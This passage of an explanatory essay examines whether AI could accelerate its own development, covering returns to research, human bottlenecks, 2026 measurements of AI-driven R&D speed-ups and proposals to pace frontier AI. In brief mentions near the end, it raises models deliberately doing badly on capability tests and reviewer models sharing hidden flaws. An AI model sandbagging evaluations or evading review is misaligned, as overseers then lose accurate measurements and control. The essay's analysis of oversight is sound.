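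Solomonoff simply assumed that more research brings proportionally faster progress. A better model would allow for discoveries getting harder to find. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024), from a research institute that measures trends in AI, uses a standard equation from growth economics:

(1/A) dA/dt = θA^(−β) E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of the software, E is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. The exponent λ accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work at once and duplicate one another's work. The returns to research, r, equal λ/β, which is the number of times the software's efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

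If AI does all the research and runs on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. Substituting this into the equation gives φ = 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 exactly when r is above 1.

If researchers never get in one another's way (λ = 1), each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. With r = 2 and a first doubling of 12 months, the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and the infinite series of doublings takes about 41 months in total. With r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 19 percent longer than the last, so there is no intelligence explosion.

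Besides fixed hardware and fully automated research, this simplified example assumes that r stays constant, that software can improve without limit, and that research requires only thinking. In practice, researchers also have to run experiments, which use computing power.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, allow for this by multiplying the exponent by a number p, so the factor becomes 2^(p(1/r − 1)). Their middle assumptions imply p = 0.3. The table shows how long software would take to improve about a thousandfold (ten doublings) if the first doubling took 12 months.

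| Returns to research (r) | Ten doublings with p = 1 | Ten doublings with p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 years | 6.5 years |
| 1.2 | 6.3 years | 8.6 years |
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 24.6 years | 12.8 years |

The threshold is r = 1 in both columns, but a low p makes the acceleration and the slowing much more gradual. With r = 2, the low p lengthens the infinite series from 41 months to about ten years.

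### How high are the returns to research?

The best data come from the chess engine Stockfish, whose developers test every proposed change and record how much it improves the program's play. Epoch AI converted those improvements into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research effort by the number of tests. It estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is just below the threshold, but the true value could easily be above it.

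The middle estimates of r were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software. These estimates are weak because the researchers had only an average rate of progress and a count of publishing authors for each field. For the US economy as a whole, r is only about 0.25 to 0.32. Research seems to produce unusually large gains in software, which makes software the most likely place for runaway progress.

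Tom Davidson works at Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. Early in 2025, he and Daniel Eth argued that the returns could be high enough for AI to accelerate its own progress without new chips. In August, Davidson and Houlden extended the estimate by starting with Epoch AI's figure for computer vision and adjusting it for the ways automated AI research would differ.

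| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: efficiency of training in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the initial training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers have no new, larger scale of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

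The adjustments change r by much more than its final distance from the threshold of 1. The first adjustment doubles r, because small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying it by about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5. Without that doubling, the other adjustments would lower r to about 0.6, and progress would slow from the start. Davidson and Houlden therefore give a wide range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60 percent probability that it is above 1.

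Their forecast also depends on how much AI speeds up research when it first replaces human researchers. They imagine a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies the labour by 900, but experiments still need computing power, so they expect software progress to become only about 8 times faster, with a range of 2 to 32. They base this estimate partly on a survey of five AI researchers, whose answers for AI progress as a whole ranged from 2 to 20 times faster.

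Davidson and Houlden also set a ceiling on software improvement. They use an estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ computing operations. If training the first AI able to do all the research took 10²⁸, software could improve about ten-thousandfold by matching human efficiency. Human learning could itself be much more efficient, since people spend little of their time studying their own specialty and don't live long enough to fill their brains. They estimate that software could improve by 6 to 16 powers of ten before reaching the ceiling, and describe this range as largely guesswork. In their model, r falls with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling.

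In Davidson and Houlden's simulations, the chance that software alone packs more than three years of AI progress into one year is about 60 percent, and the chance that it packs in more than ten is about 20 percent. They think that packing thirty years into one would take a major change in how AI works.

This is a fast transition, but in the middle case the feedback loop adds little to it. When r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 about a sixth of the way to the ceiling, counted in doublings. By then progress is only 10 to 15 percent faster than it was when AI took over the research. Nearly all of the gain in speed comes from the first jump, when a very large number of AI researchers replace a small number of human ones. Someone who thinks an explosion must keep accelerating might not call the middle case an explosion. The result is closer to Good's picture when r is well above 1 and the ceiling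 is far away, which Davidson and Houlden consider possible but unlikely.

### Better chips and more chips

These figures assume that hardware stands still, which is cautious, since AI companies keep buying chips. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops:

- In the software loop, AI improves the programs and training methods that produce AI.
- In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips, which run more AI.
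- In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, along with the power stations and machinery they need.

The software loop could run fastest, because a company can install a better program on its existing computers. A new chip design must be manufactured, and a new factory takes years to build. The slower loops still matter, partly because they lower the threshold for a runaway. If the number of chips doubles each time the software does, research effort quadruples, and growth accelerates if r is above 0.5. Stockfish's 0.83 would be enough. The figure of 0.32 for the whole US economy would be enough only if chips doubled more than twice for every doubling of software.

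Epoch AI gives another reason to doubt that software could improve much without more hardware. Hardware and software have improved at similar rates, perhaps because researchers need larger computers to try out more complex ideas. If so, software progress on a fixed stock of chips would be slower than past trends suggest. Davidson and Houlden make two downward adjustments for this, but nobody knows whether the adjustments are large enough, because nobody has seen AI research continue for years without new hardware.

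None of the three loops needs enhanced people. Chip factories might need many ordinary workers until robots could replace them, and until that happens the pace of construction would depend partly on how fast people can work.

### Do the easy gains run out?

In the 1998 exchange about Vinge's essay, Robin Hanson objected that people who predict an intelligence explosion take the difficulty of the next step for granted. He asked readers to imagine an engineer making itself one percent smarter, over and over. If the task stays equally hard, each round takes about one percent less time than the last, and if the first round takes a month, infinitely many rounds fit into 101 months. But people usually make the easiest improvements first. If each round is two percent harder than the last, each also takes longer, and there is no explosion.

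Hanson pointed out that students get better at learning as they go through school, yet the value of further schooling eventually falls. He also noted that computers had made chip engineers far more productive for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the engineers' tasks got harder too.

Thorstad makes the same objection with newer data. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Keeping Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 required an eighteenfold rise in research effort. Thorstad argues that using AI researchers would not remove the problem, because the difficulty lies in the task itself.

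The chip figures refute Solomonoff's assumption, but they don't show that a feedback loop would die out. If progress sped up in proportion to research, eighteen times the effort should have cut the two-year doubling time for chips to about six weeks. Over those 43 years, chips doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times. So although improvements got much harder to find, each doubling of effort still produced about five doublings of the product, which makes r roughly 5. Progress didn't accelerate because the research depended on human engineers, whose numbers did not double whenever chips did. That limit would be gone if AI supplied the research effort.

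Falling research productivity rules out an explosion only if it falls fast enough to push r below 1, and the evidence on whether it does so in AI software is mixed. Hanson and Thorstad have a stronger case about the long run, because even if r starts above 1, it is unlikely to stay there through many powers of ten.

Thorstad gives a good example of extending an accelerating curve too far. In 1960, researchers fitted a hyperbola to the growth of the world's population and predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. It is now a little over eight billion. In one of Bostrom's models of an intelligence explosion, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. This requires each gain in intelligence to make the next one easier, but Thorstad shows that the history of chips, which Bostrom used as support, is evidence for the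 opposite.

Hanson doubted that greater intelligence alone would produce runaway growth, but he never denied that machines could bring very fast growth. Sandberg describes an economic model of Hanson's in which the economy doubles every few months once machines can replace human workers, even though technology improves no faster than before. Companies can build new machine workers to meet demand, whereas human workers take twenty years to grow up. The people in this model are unenhanced.

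### How much intelligence does a doubling buy?

Another objection is that a doubling in software need not double intelligence. Thorstad points to chess and Go, where exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in playing strength. Weather forecasting and protein structure prediction show the same pattern. If intelligence grows this slowly compared with its inputs, explosive growth in the inputs might produce only an ordinary rise in intelligence.

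Part of this comes from the choice of scale. In chess, every 400 points of Elo rating lead multiply the stronger player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Nobody has found a natural unit for intelligence that would settle which description is right. The objection is still a good reason not to treat "a million times more efficient" as "a million times smarter".

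Davidson and Houlden borrow a rough estimate of the effect of a million-fold rise in effective computing power, equivalent to about six years of AI progress at the recent pace. A company that began with 30,000 AI researchers as good as the top human experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, would end up with 30 million, each thinking at 120 times human speed. Each would also surpass the top human expert by about three times the gap between that expert and a median one at a leading AI company.

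Such machines would be much better than any person at AI research. If they were equally good in most other fields, they would meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. They would probably fall short of Chalmers's AI++, which is mainly what Thorstad disputes. A software explosion could therefore produce superintelligence even if Thorstad is right about AI++.

### What would the machines have to wait for?

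The philosopher Max More, who also took part in the 1998 exchange, accepted that human-level AI would come but doubted that much greater intelligence would quickly follow. He argued that a very fast mind would still have to wait for the results of experiments, and would need money and the cooperation of slower people and organizations. He also noted that the world already had plenty of human-level intelligence, but human scientists had not used it to make themselves smarter. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with large gains in intelligence taking years, decades or even centuries.

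More's comparison with human scientists is the weakest part of his argument. Scientists can't copy themselves or freely rewrite their own brains, while a company can copy an AI and test thousands of altered versions. His point about waiting is stronger, and Thorstad states it more precisely. If nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the rest can't speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster.

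If a tenth of AI research were unavoidable waiting, that would do little to stop the explosion Davidson and Houlden describe, because research could still speed up tenfold, and they expect an eightfold speed-up at the start. If half were waiting, research could at most double in speed. The disagreement is therefore about how much of the research is unavoidable waiting. AI experiments run on computers, so they don't have to wait for patients to recover or crops to grow, but they still take time. Researchers interviewed for the *AI 2027* forecast guessed that with a tenth of the computing power they would progress about 40 percent more slowly. That suggests they could work around a shortage of experiments fairly well, although they might not be able to work around one a thousand times worse.

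Davidson and Houlden's equation also optimistically assumes that extra thinking can make up for a lack of experiments without limit, though with diminishing returns. If some experiments are indispensable, the real speed-up would stop at a fixed maximum however many AI researchers the company added.

More's point about institutions applies better to what happens after the explosion. A drug designed by a machine must still go through trials and regulatory approval. But an AI company could improve its software for a year without needing help or permission from many outsiders. Superintelligence might therefore arrive quickly and then take much longer to change the rest of the world.

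People inside the company could slow the loop as well. Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses to understand the new systems, check that they are safe or assess the legal risks. If unenhanced human reviewers took three months over each doubling in the example with r = 2, the time the machines need for their own work would still shrink towards zero, but no doubling could take less than three months. Growth would settle at about sixteenfold a year, which is very fast but no longer accelerating. A developer could keep such reviews as long as it liked, although a rival that skipped them would pull ahead.

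## How much does AI progress still depend on people?

AI companies now leave much of the work of building AI to AI, but people still decide what to work on and approve the results. The human share of the work limits how fast AI can improve, so a runaway would require that share to keep shrinking. It has already shrunk a good deal. The best outside measurement suggests that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. People may also choose to keep some of the work, and in 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies proposed limits that would make this easier.

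### The ceiling set by human work

Suppose that people have to do a share *h* of the work at their old speed, and machines do the rest *s* times as fast. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

However fast the machines become, this factor never exceeds 1/h. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Thorstad's point about waiting for experiments is another case of it.

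| Share of the work people keep | Speed-up if machines are 10 times as fast | Speed-up if machines are 100 times as fast | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When people keep a tenth of the work and machines do the rest 100 times as fast, the human tenth takes up 92 percent of the time, and faster machines hardly help any more. The maximum overall speedup doubles each time AI halves the share of the work that people still do. If that share stays fixed, so does the maximum, however high the returns to research are.

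Enhanced researchers could also raise the ceiling, from tenfold to twentyfold if they did the human tenth of the work twice as fast. AI would have the same effect if it took on half of that tenth, without the wait for a generation of enhanced children to grow up. Hiring more ordinary people helps with work they can divide, such as checking code. It helps less with choosing a research direction, because decisions rarely speed up in proportion to the number of people making them.

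### How much faster has progress become?

According to *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, some observers see AI's growing role in AI research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Both groups would expect AI to write a lot of code, so the amount of code doesn't show which group is right. A change in the pace of AI progress would be better evidence.

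In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its research in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the main figures. AI wrote more than 75 percent of the company's production code. Between April and September, the share of code changes that staff left entirely to an AI agent rose from 7.5 to 11.9 percent, so about 88 percent still needed a person. DeepMind also surveyed 12 senior staff and tracked its models on an index of 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April and by 0.118 from then on. That is about 30 percent faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the data are consistent with either a modest speed-up or none.

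The 88 percent is not the *h* of the formula, because it gives equal weight to a change that a programmer wrote almost from scratch and one that a programmer corrected in two minutes. If the agents' changes took no time but every change that needed a person took as long as it used to, coding would be only 1.14 times as fast as before. If AI also halved the time for the changes that needed a person, coding would be about 2.3 times as fast.

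Six weeks after the report, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave the Financial Times a more optimistic account. He credited recursive self-improvement with speeding up the company's releases, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). He meant that AI helps people develop the next AI. Other writers use the term only for an AI that builds its successor without people, which nobody has achieved. The report's code figures end in September, and things may have changed since then, but the report is still better evidence than the interview because it contains measurements.

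METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They examined internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen people. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

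The estimate is based largely on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other analysis methods gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, mainly by assisting researchers rather than working alone.

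The index warrants caution because it covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI tends to improve fastest, and because progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check but says the details could show competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A doubling is therefore plausible, and some acceleration is fairly likely. Anthropic's low-end figure of 1.4 is close to DeepMind's 1.3.

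Staff who use the tools every day report much larger gains. The table compares METR's result with figures from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and the staff estimates in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

| What changed at Anthropic | Date | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own output, by the median estimate of 130 staff | March 2026 | 4 |
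| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 | 8 |
| Productivity of people using the best internal model, by their own average estimate | October 2026 | 12 |
| Pace at which the models improve, as METR estimated it | October 2026 | About 2 |

Amdahl's law could explain much of the gap between the last two rows. If AI made people 12 times faster at part of the work and left the rest unchanged, a twofold overall speedup would mean that the unchanged part made up about 45 percent of the original work. Even far better help with the same tasks could then raise the overall speedup to only about 2.2 times. If AI actually made people only four times faster at those tasks, the unchanged part would be a third of the original work, and the limit would be 3 times. Some of that unchanged part is probably time spent waiting for experiments rather than human work.

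METR treated the figure of 12 as very weak evidence because it came from informal polls that people answered with little effort. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, open-source programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had slowed them down by about as much. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people haven't necessarily become better at estimating their effect. Lines of code are no more reliable, since AI may write more lines for the same result, and Anthropic itself says its eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain.

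OpenAI asked its researchers a question that takes more thought: what would they give up to keep their coding agents for three months? According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing power. If a team with agents could lose 40 percent of its people and still get as much done, each remaining person would be doing the work of about 1.7 people. This estimate still rests on opinion, but it is much closer to METR's doubling than to a factor of 12.

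### Doing the work and choosing it

AI has advanced fastest at carrying out work that somebody has already specified. OpenAI estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 percent of those that involved launching one and 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. The human share of the work is therefore shrinking unevenly, and the parts that are slowest to automate will limit how fast AI progresses overall.

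AI can already do better than people on tasks with a clear goal and an automatic score. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs are unlikely to speed up by as much.

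Choosing what to work on is a different skill, and the evidence that AI has it is mixed. Anthropic gave Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23 in a week. The agents reached 97 in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

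Anthropic also tested how well Claude could choose the next step in an investigation. Its staff found 129 moments in real research sessions when a person had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only what had happened up to then, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the person's choice 51 percent of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, Claude's suggestion was better only about 20 percent of the time. The models are improving, but the test doesn't establish that they have better research judgement than people.

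Agents did less well in an independent test. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked them to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The best agents achieved at most 15 percent of that method's gain, although they spent thousands of dollars on computing time for experiments. The test covers only one discovery, and others might be easier for AI to match, but it is closer to a whole research project than most benchmarks are.

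Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up progress even if it never became good at choosing problems. Ideas that transform the field come years apart, and most progress between them comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Anthropic estimates that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If people kept 5 percent of the work and did it at their current pace, progress could become at most 20 times faster. The estimate may be too low, because a bad choice of problem wastes all the machine work that follows, and the time people spend choosing doesn't reflect that waste.

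### Approving the results

Checking takes more of people's time as AI speeds up the work. Engineers who spent a tenth of their time reviewing code would need to spend eight-tenths if they produced eight times as much code and reviewed it at the same speed. Human code review has become one of Anthropic's bottlenecks.

One answer is to let AI do the checking as well. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. When the company ran it on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its website. Engineers had missed all of these bugs. But if a model has a hidden flaw, a reviewer built from the same model may share it, and then the second check adds little.

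People choose research problems because AI isn't yet good enough at that, but they approve the results partly to stay in control. Control is the main reason they may go on approving results even after AI becomes better at finding mistakes. At DeepMind, people check every code change before release. Kavukcuoglu said Google would keep human oversight because it worries about losing control as systems become more capable (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*).

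A person's approval gives little control if they don't understand what they are approving. One Anthropic employee, quoted in the June report, wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". A company could require human approval for every change and still let the human share of the thinking fall close to zero. That would remove the limit on speed, along with most of the protection that people were supposed to provide.

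### Slowing the loop on purpose

People who want to keep humans involved in AI development mostly ask for rules that bind everyone, because rivals could overtake a company that reviews carefully. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the leading companies to slow down. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, while President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed.

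Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the call into an outline for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists the main elements:

- Companies would have to assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees.
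- A powerful new model could not help develop its successors for 60 to 90 days.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

The waiting period affects the feedback loop most directly. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), because it would keep the loop from accelerating out of control and give people time to study each model. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, except for safety work. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety and security by January.

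A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow at most four to six turns of the loop a year, compared with 26 for a 14-day wait. Like any fixed review time, it would limit the pace of progress without stopping it, because older models could keep helping with research during the wait. A company could also respond by making each turn a larger step, and a regulator could then extend the wait, as Amodei's plan allows.

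Some critics think this is far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to Amodei's basic assumption that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a three-month wait would only give people time to study systems they do not know how to make safe.

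Critics in the industry make the opposite complaint. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules in their favour, since they can afford the most lawyers. These worries are reasonable for any powerful regulator. They are reasons to restrain the regulator, but they don't show that the waiting period would fail.

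International competition is a harder problem. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, and the same worry applies, less strongly, to any delay. He estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. According to Anthropic's June report, a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, so each side would struggle to check that the other had slowed down. Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with strict limits on China's access to chips and stolen software. That might preserve the American lead for a while, but it would not give China a reason to slow down too.

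On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise that limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Their plan directly restricts how capable AI becomes, whereas Amodei's waiting period restricts how soon each model can help with the next.

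To enforce such a limit, companies need a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, and a lower score is better. Perplexity is precise, takes little compute to measure, and still shows differences between models that would all get full marks on an exam.

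Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model when it succeeds at a task, which can make it much better at research without making it better at predicting text. A company at its perplexity limit could therefore keep improving its models this way. This objection is serious because perplexity would miss most of the abilities that drive the feedback loop. Limits based on tests of actual research work would work better, but companies would have to keep inventing harder tests and make sure that models were not deliberately doing badly on them.

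## Can people be enhanced without an intelligence explosion following?

If limits on AI held for several decades, people might become much more intelligent before machines did. But enhancement that begins with embryos can't speed up the way self-improving software might, because children need about 25 years to grow up and train as researchers. Some writers expect enhanced people to start an intelligence explosion among themselves, but such people are more likely to cause one by building better AI.

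### The case for a biological explosion

In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky thought that people made smarter by brain-computer interfaces would probably design the next generation of interfaces, which would make people smarter again. *The biological intelligence explosion*, an online forum post, similarly argues that geneticists who edited their own genes would think more clearly, discover more genes worth editing, and repeat the process.

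The philosopher David Pearce develops the idea at greater length in *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), where he distinguishes changes that parents make to their future children from changes that adults make to themselves. He expects the changes to children to add up over "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years", which he calls "not a BioSingularity". The explosion in his title comes from adults rewriting their own genes, a few at first and eventually hundreds, with software doing most of the difficult work. He expects living minds to drive the process partly because he believes that digital computers are not conscious and that the fullest kind of superintelligence has to be.

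### Waiting for children to grow up

Suppose each round of enhancement takes at least *T* years, because the people it produces must grow up before they can design the next one. After *t* years, at most *t*/*T* rounds are complete. Each adds a finite gain, so the total is finite at every date, however large the gains are. In the software example with returns to research of 2, by contrast, the rounds got shorter and all of them fitted into 41 months, which is too short for even one generation of enhanced children to grow up.

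Slow rounds of enhancement can still add up to a large gain. If the first enhanced children are born in year 0 and each generation designs the next at age 25, four generations will have grown up after a century. The table assumes a first gain of 10 IQ points, somewhat more than the 7 points that selecting from ten embryos with Nucleus's score would give.

| Size of each later gain | Total after 25 years | After 50 years | After 75 years | After 100 years |
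|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth smaller than the last | 10 | 18 | 24 | 30 |
| Same as the last | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Half as large again | 10 | 25 | 48 | 81 |
| Twice as large | 10 | 30 | 70 | 150 |

The last two rows include a feedback loop, because smarter generations find larger improvements. If scores that high are meaningful, the fourth generation in the last row might well be superintelligent, but reaching it would take a hundred years.

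In the row with equal gains, the average member of the fourth generation would be more intelligent than about 99.6 percent of people today. One reader of *The biological intelligence explosion* remarked that a planet full of Einsteins might count as a singularity even without an explosion, because nobody today could predict what such a society would do.

The example's assumptions are generous. Its researchers finish the next method as soon as they turn 25, and nobody waits to see whether the previous generation stays healthy into middle age. Only the first row accounts for Hanson's point that people usually find the easiest improvements first.

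It also assumes that enhanced people have children only with each other. If they all chose unenhanced partners of average intelligence, each child would inherit about half of the enhanced parent's advantage before any new selection. With a gain of 10 points per generation, the total after a century would be about 19 points instead of 40.

The example may be too pessimistic about the size of the gain, because ordinary scientists would keep improving the methods while the children grew up. If iterated embryo selection worked, one generation might gain far more than 10 points. But that gain would come from the work of people who are already adults, and the children's own intelligence would still contribute nothing for about 25 years.

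### Enhancing adults

If researchers could enhance themselves, they would not have to wait for enhanced children to grow up. If each round took five years, a century would allow twenty rounds instead of four. If each round made researchers 10 percent more productive, four rounds would multiply their productivity by about 1.5, and twenty would multiply it by 6.7. The speed of growth would still be limited, because people would need time to design a change, undergo it and find out whether it worked.

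Nobody can yet raise an adult's intelligence by gene editing. The editing has to reach a large share of the brain's cells without changing the wrong genes, and the immune system attacks the viruses that usually carry the editing tools. Some of the variants that affect intelligence may also act while the brain is developing, so adding them to an adult brain might have little effect.

Evolution is another reason to expect that simple ways of increasing intelligence tend to have drawbacks. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* discusses this idea as "Algernon's law", named after the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*. If a simple change would have made our ancestors more intelligent without drawbacks, and intelligence helped them survive and have children, evolution would probably have made that change already.

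Pearce cites an experiment in which Joe Tsien and colleagues gave mice extra copies of the gene for NR2B, part of a receptor in the brain. The mice learned better but were also more sensitive to pain. Pearce imagines a person who makes the same change and then adds a variant of another gene, SCN9A, to dull the pain. But some mutations in SCN9A remove the ability to feel pain altogether, which is dangerous because people then fail to notice injuries. Each correction needs testing together with all the others, and the number of combinations grows very quickly.

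There are some ways around Algernon's law. Modern people can use resources that evolution could not count on, such as plentiful food, so a brain that burned more energy might now be sustainable. *The biological intelligence explosion* suggested that a person could support a brain that used ten times the usual energy, since athletes keep up a similar total output for hours. A reader replied that such a brain would need about twice the blood flow that the whole body normally receives, and would also have to get rid of the heat and waste. The author conceded that a tenfold increase might be too much. A smaller increase might be possible, but it would leave less room for an intelligence explosion.

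Pearce admits that proper trials in long-lived humans would take decades and that ethics committees would probably reject most of them. He expects "biohackers" to go ahead without permission. Skipping approval might make each attempt quicker, but it would be a poor way to learn. Someone who edits twenty genes and feels cleverer doesn't know which edit helped, or whether any did. If a harmful effect took ten years to appear, thousands of people might have copied the edits by then.

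Pearce answers that computers will simulate the edits first. That would help a lot, but a program that could predict how hundreds of genetic changes affect a living brain would be an extremely capable scientific tool. AI that good could probably speed up AI research too, and software improves much faster than a brain can.

### A century of rising test scores

In 1998, Hanson used the Flynn effect as evidence against an explosion. He pointed out that average IQ scores had risen dramatically over a century as people found better ways to think and teach, but that the rise had not accelerated.

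The gains were large but less steady than Hanson suggested. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* puts the worldwide increase between 1909 and 2013 at about 30 points. According to *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, the rise sped up and slowed down at different times, and scores have recently fallen in several countries. This does not weaken Hanson's argument much, because an intelligence explosion should have produced ever larger gains.

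It is less clear what the scores measured. Few people believe that the whole rise was a gain in general intelligence, which would mean that half the population is now as bright as the top 2 percent were in 1909.

Researchers look for an answer by comparing gains on different parts of the tests. People who do well on one kind of question tend to do well on the others, and psychologists summarize this tendency as a general ability called *g*. If *g* had risen, we might expect the largest gains on the questions that reflect it best.

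*To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,187 children from a twin study in Louisville, Kentucky, tested between 1957 and 1999. Children born later scored higher, but the gains on the test's 11 parts did not closely follow how strongly each part was related to *g*. Scores on puzzles and pattern tasks rose more than expected, and scores on verbal tasks rose less.

Some researchers call gains of this kind "hollow", because people may have become better at certain tasks without becoming more intelligent. Others reply that better living conditions let people specialize, so uneven gains are to be expected. Specialization should also make abilities less closely connected. Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024), in *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, found a hint of this among 1,392 Austrian residents in samples from 2005, 2011 and 2018. Scores rose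 in every area, while the share of the variation explained by a single common factor fell from 90.8 to 89.2 percent, a drop too small to be statistically significant.

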